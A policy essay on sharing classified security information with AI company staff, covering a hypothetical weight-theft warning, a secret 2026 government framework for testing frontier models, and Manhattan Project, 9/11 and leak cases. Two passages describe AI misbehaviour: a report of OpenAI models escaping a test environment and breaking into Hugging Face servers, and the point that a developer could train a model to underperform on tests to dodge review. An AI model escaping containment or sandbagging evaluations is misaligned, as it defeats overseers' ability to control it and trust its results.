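Suppose that on Monday a US intelligence agency intercepts a conversation between foreign hackers. They have stolen a password from a supplier that maintains an AI company's backup system, and they plan to use it on Saturday night to copy the weights of an unreleased model. On Tuesday the agency briefs the company's security officer, who has a clearance, but the four engineers who run the backup system don't have clearances.

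A cleared employee who tells her uncleared colleagues what she heard breaks her nondisclosure agreement and possibly the law. She could tell them only to be extra careful this weekend, which gives nothing away, but they wouldn't know what to do. She needs the agency to approve a version they can act on.

| What the security officer heard | What the engineers could receive |
|---|---|
| The agency intercepted a conversation between hackers | Nothing |
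| The hackers have one supplier's password | Change the passwords on every supplier's account by noon on Friday |
| They plan to copy the weights through the backup system | Block large transfers out of that system until further notice |
| They tested the password two weeks ago from rented servers | Search the past month's logs for these addresses, and call the security officer if any appear |
| The agency considers the information reliable | Treat this as urgent, even if it disrupts backups |

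Changing every supplier's password hides which one the agency knows about. The hackers may notice, but they might not suspect an intercept, because companies often change passwords.

An agency could easily leave out the last row. Engineers who interrupt backups risk losing days of training work, and they will want to know whether the threat justifies that risk. If the summary doesn't tell them, an executive has to order the interruption, perhaps without knowing the reason either.

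How quickly the agency approves the text matters as much as the wording. If the agency approves it on Wednesday, the engineers have three days before the theft, but if approval takes five days, the text reaches them on Sunday, after the theft.

Even a good summary can miss something that only the engineers know. One of them might know of an old maintenance connection that lets the supplier into the backup system without a password. He would close it if he knew the attack was coming through the supplier, but an instruction to change passwords may not remind him of it. The security officer could reduce this risk by asking the engineers, without explaining why, to list every way a supplier can reach the system.

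### Managers, mistakes and departures

Narrow access also makes it harder to manage people. If an engineer spends six months on a project inside a compartment, her uncleared manager cannot tell whether she is making slow progress on a hard problem or doing poor work. An executive deciding whether to give the project five more engineers has to rely on the people working on it, who may want it to continue. The company can ask for the manager to be cleared and admitted to the compartment, but this increases the number of people with access.

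A small group is also worse at finding its own mistakes. If each person who can read a classified test has a 10 percent chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. But more readers also mean a higher risk of a leak, which was 0.1 percent per person each year in the earlier illustration.

| People with access | Chance that someone notices the error | Chance of a leak in a year |
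|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 30 | 96% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 26% |

Increasing the group from three readers to 30 raises the chance of finding the error by 69 percentage points and the risk of a leak by less than three. Increasing it from 30 to 300 raises the chance of finding the error by only four points and the risk of a leak by about 23. Both rates are invented, and colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same errors, so real groups will find the error less often than the middle column shows. But the first few extra readers probably help much more than the last few hundred, which favors a group that is small but not tiny.

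Departures are a problem mainly for very small groups. If each person has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a year, a company with one informed employee has a 15 percent chance of losing that person. With two, the chance of losing both is about 2 percent. This again assumes that people leave independently, but senior researchers sometimes leave together. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three other senior researchers to start a company.

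If the only informed person leaves, her classified notes stay in a secure room that none of her former colleagues may enter. A replacement without a Top Secret clearance would wait about eight months for one, on current averages, and she could not brief him until he had it.

### The secret framework for testing frontier models

The US government's program for testing new AI models shows how these problems can arise between the government and the industry. The White House order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

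The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and the White House has also kept the framework from the public, although it is unclassified. Officials finished the framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On August 4, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included those three as well as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that weren't invited learned about it from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download.

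The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. The model would be held in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so the limit could apply during the last weeks before launch, when engineers may still be fixing faults.

#### Did company staff need clearances?

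It is not publicly known whether any company staff have seen the thresholds, or whether they needed clearances to do so. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention clearances for company staff. Under the ordinary rules, anyone would need a clearance to see a classified threshold unless officials made an exception.

The August meeting does not settle the question because it concerned the unclassified framework, which people can discuss without a clearance. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the main terms were still not clearly defined, which is weak evidence that officials did not disclose the threshold there. They may have disclosed it at a separate classified session, but no public account describes one.

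The NSA might also tell a company that its model is covered without revealing the threshold. The company would know to prepare for a review, but its engineers would not know how far above the threshold the model was or which ability had put it there. A large company with cleared staff might be able to get more detail, but a start-up with none probably could not, even if officials were willing to help.

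#### Objections from smaller companies and outsiders

Semafor reported that some people in the industry feared companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about the reviews. Makers of open models worried that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, and companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit them at all. But exclusion also spares these companies a review, which could help those trying to catch up with the leaders.

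Outside researchers object that they cannot check the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. In September the group helped lead a coalition of more than two dozen organizations from the left and right that asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

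The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* makes the more specific criticism that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The memo proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, work with the agencies involved, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision. A defender of narrow access could accept this proposal because it would add independent review while giving access to few additional people.

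In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, argues that outside evaluators working on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government tests for it.

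The incident also partly supports the other side. OpenAI chose who would investigate, and the two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. The public learned a great deal because a few people with access published their findings.

#### The government's reasons

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That explains why the benchmarks are classified, but not why the government withheld an unclassified framework. An official told Axios only that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons.

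Campus Technology's article *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* makes a better case for secrecy than the official did. Publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them to avoid a review. Publishing which agencies take part, how a company applies or how it can appeal creates neither danger. In August, five Democratic senators asked for much the same division between public and secret material. They wanted a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary.

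Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the unclassified records on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found nearly all of the substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know who had access to it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has refused to release information about it.

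More clearances would do little to resolve most of these complaints. An independent researcher with a Top Secret clearance has no more right to read the framework than one without, because the White House chooses whom to show it to. Clearances could help outside experts see the benchmarks, if officials agreed that they needed to. No outsider has yet shown that the benchmarks contain a serious error, though outsiders would have had little chance of finding one.

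### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

General Groves wanted each person on the Manhattan Project to know only what their job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, resisted this. He held a regular colloquium at which scientists from different divisions discussed the whole project, because one division might have the solution to another's problem. Groves disliked the colloquium but accepted it.

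In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described what could happen without such openness. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating uranium for the bomb, but security rules kept them from learning how it worked. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how they handled uranium dissolved in water and realized that they might cause an accident. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start with much less uranium than it would need in dry metal. Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff be told, and after Feynman went to explain the danger, they changed the plant.

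This is one of the clearest historical cases of secrecy nearly hurting the people it was meant to help. The workers did not know that the amount of water mattered, so they could not have asked about it. An AI company could face a similar problem if engineers stored or combined files without knowing that a classified test had found the files dangerous.

Feynman also recalled young Army technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos without knowing their purpose. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman had also just taken over the group, and its members had found faster methods, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from knowing the purpose.

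The openness had a drawback, since at least four Soviet spies worked at the laboratory. Tighter compartments would probably not have kept the plutonium bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs, because he worked on it, but they might have limited what else he could report.

AI companies can't easily copy the Los Alamos arrangement. The scientists there lived behind a fence, and the Army read their mail and restricted their travel, while AI researchers live at home and can leave for a competitor at short notice. The Los Alamos case supports open discussion within a research team that faces a hard, unfamiliar problem, but it gives less reason to tell the whole company.

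### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies had failed to share information that might have helped them find two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. The CIA knew in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa and learned that March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for either man to be added to a watchlist until late August 2001.

When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar, an FBI analyst told an experienced criminal investigator that he could not join the search. She believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it, but the commission concluded in its 2004 report that she had misunderstood them. The commission also criticized excessive classification and compartments, and argued that agencies weighed the risk of disclosing information but not the risk of withholding it.

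The CIA and FBI staff in this story already held clearances. Clearing more people would not have helped unless the agencies had also changed whom they shared information with, and an AI company with 500 cleared engineers could fail in the same way. A cautious employee who is unsure of the rules will usually stay silent, because a leak can end a career and people often don't notice when someone fails to share a warning.

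The commission knew in hindsight which two names mattered, while officials in 2001 had thousands of reports to deal with. It wrote only that the men might have been found, so its report does not prove that wider sharing would have stopped the attacks. The report also dealt mainly with sharing between large agencies. A single company has fewer barriers, since its security officer can walk over to an engineer's desk.

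### Snowden and Teixeira

Agencies shared information more widely after 2001, and some people with broad access later leaked what they found. Edward Snowden worked as a systems administrator before leaking NSA files in 2013. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said he had taken 1.5 million documents, far more than any one job could have required.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in 2023, when he was 21, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following year.

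The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had given its computer staff weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. Explaining the purpose of the work had seemed to help the technicians at Los Alamos. The inspector general judged that the briefings gave staff more classified detail than they needed and made colleagues less sure when to question someone's need to know. Supervisors had noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but did not cut off his access. The inspector general concluded that prompt reporting could have shortened the leak by months.

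Both leakers kept computer systems running, as an AI company's engineers do when they maintain a model on a classified network. Their cases are a strong reason to restrict what such engineers can browse and to log what they open, but a weaker reason to keep the four backup engineers from hearing about one stolen password, since someone who knows a single fact can leak only that fact. Millions of people have held clearances since 2001, and two famous leaks are not enough to estimate how likely a cleared person is to leak.

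### Getting warnings out in time

People who favor narrow access can accept much of this history and still keep the cleared group small. The 9/11 Commission itself recommended that agencies begin each report with a useful version that as many people as possible can read, and restrict only the further detail. An agency that did this could have sent the backup engineers their instructions on Tuesday, instead of waiting until after the briefing to start removing the secrets.

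Public warnings can be specific. In May 2023, US agencies and their allies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. The advisory named China and listed commands the hackers used, so that network engineers could search for them. Microsoft had studied the same group and published its own findings that day, which probably made it easier for the agencies to go public. An agency risks much more by publishing a warning when its only source is an intercepted conversation.

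In July 2026 the White House launched another channel, GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and other businesses can share information about software flaws and prioritize them. Protect Democracy notes that information sharing through GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields participants from liability. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and by the time of the lawsuit Congress had extended it only for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that without the protection, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

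Companies can also prepare. A security officer and her engineers could agree in advance on a few emergency plans, such as cutting off all suppliers or stopping every large transfer. She could then order one within minutes of leaving a classified briefing, and the engineers would know she would not do so lightly. Regular drills would help hide the real alarms.

These methods suit warnings that call for a definite action. They are much less useful for repairing a model on a classified network, because an agency cannot summarize the important facts until someone who can see the data has identified them.

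They also fail when an agency cannot approve any wording in time. The company would then need at least one of the four backup engineers to be cleared already. The rule against keeping a cache of cleared employees would make it hard to clear that engineer in advance unless he also had classified work to do.
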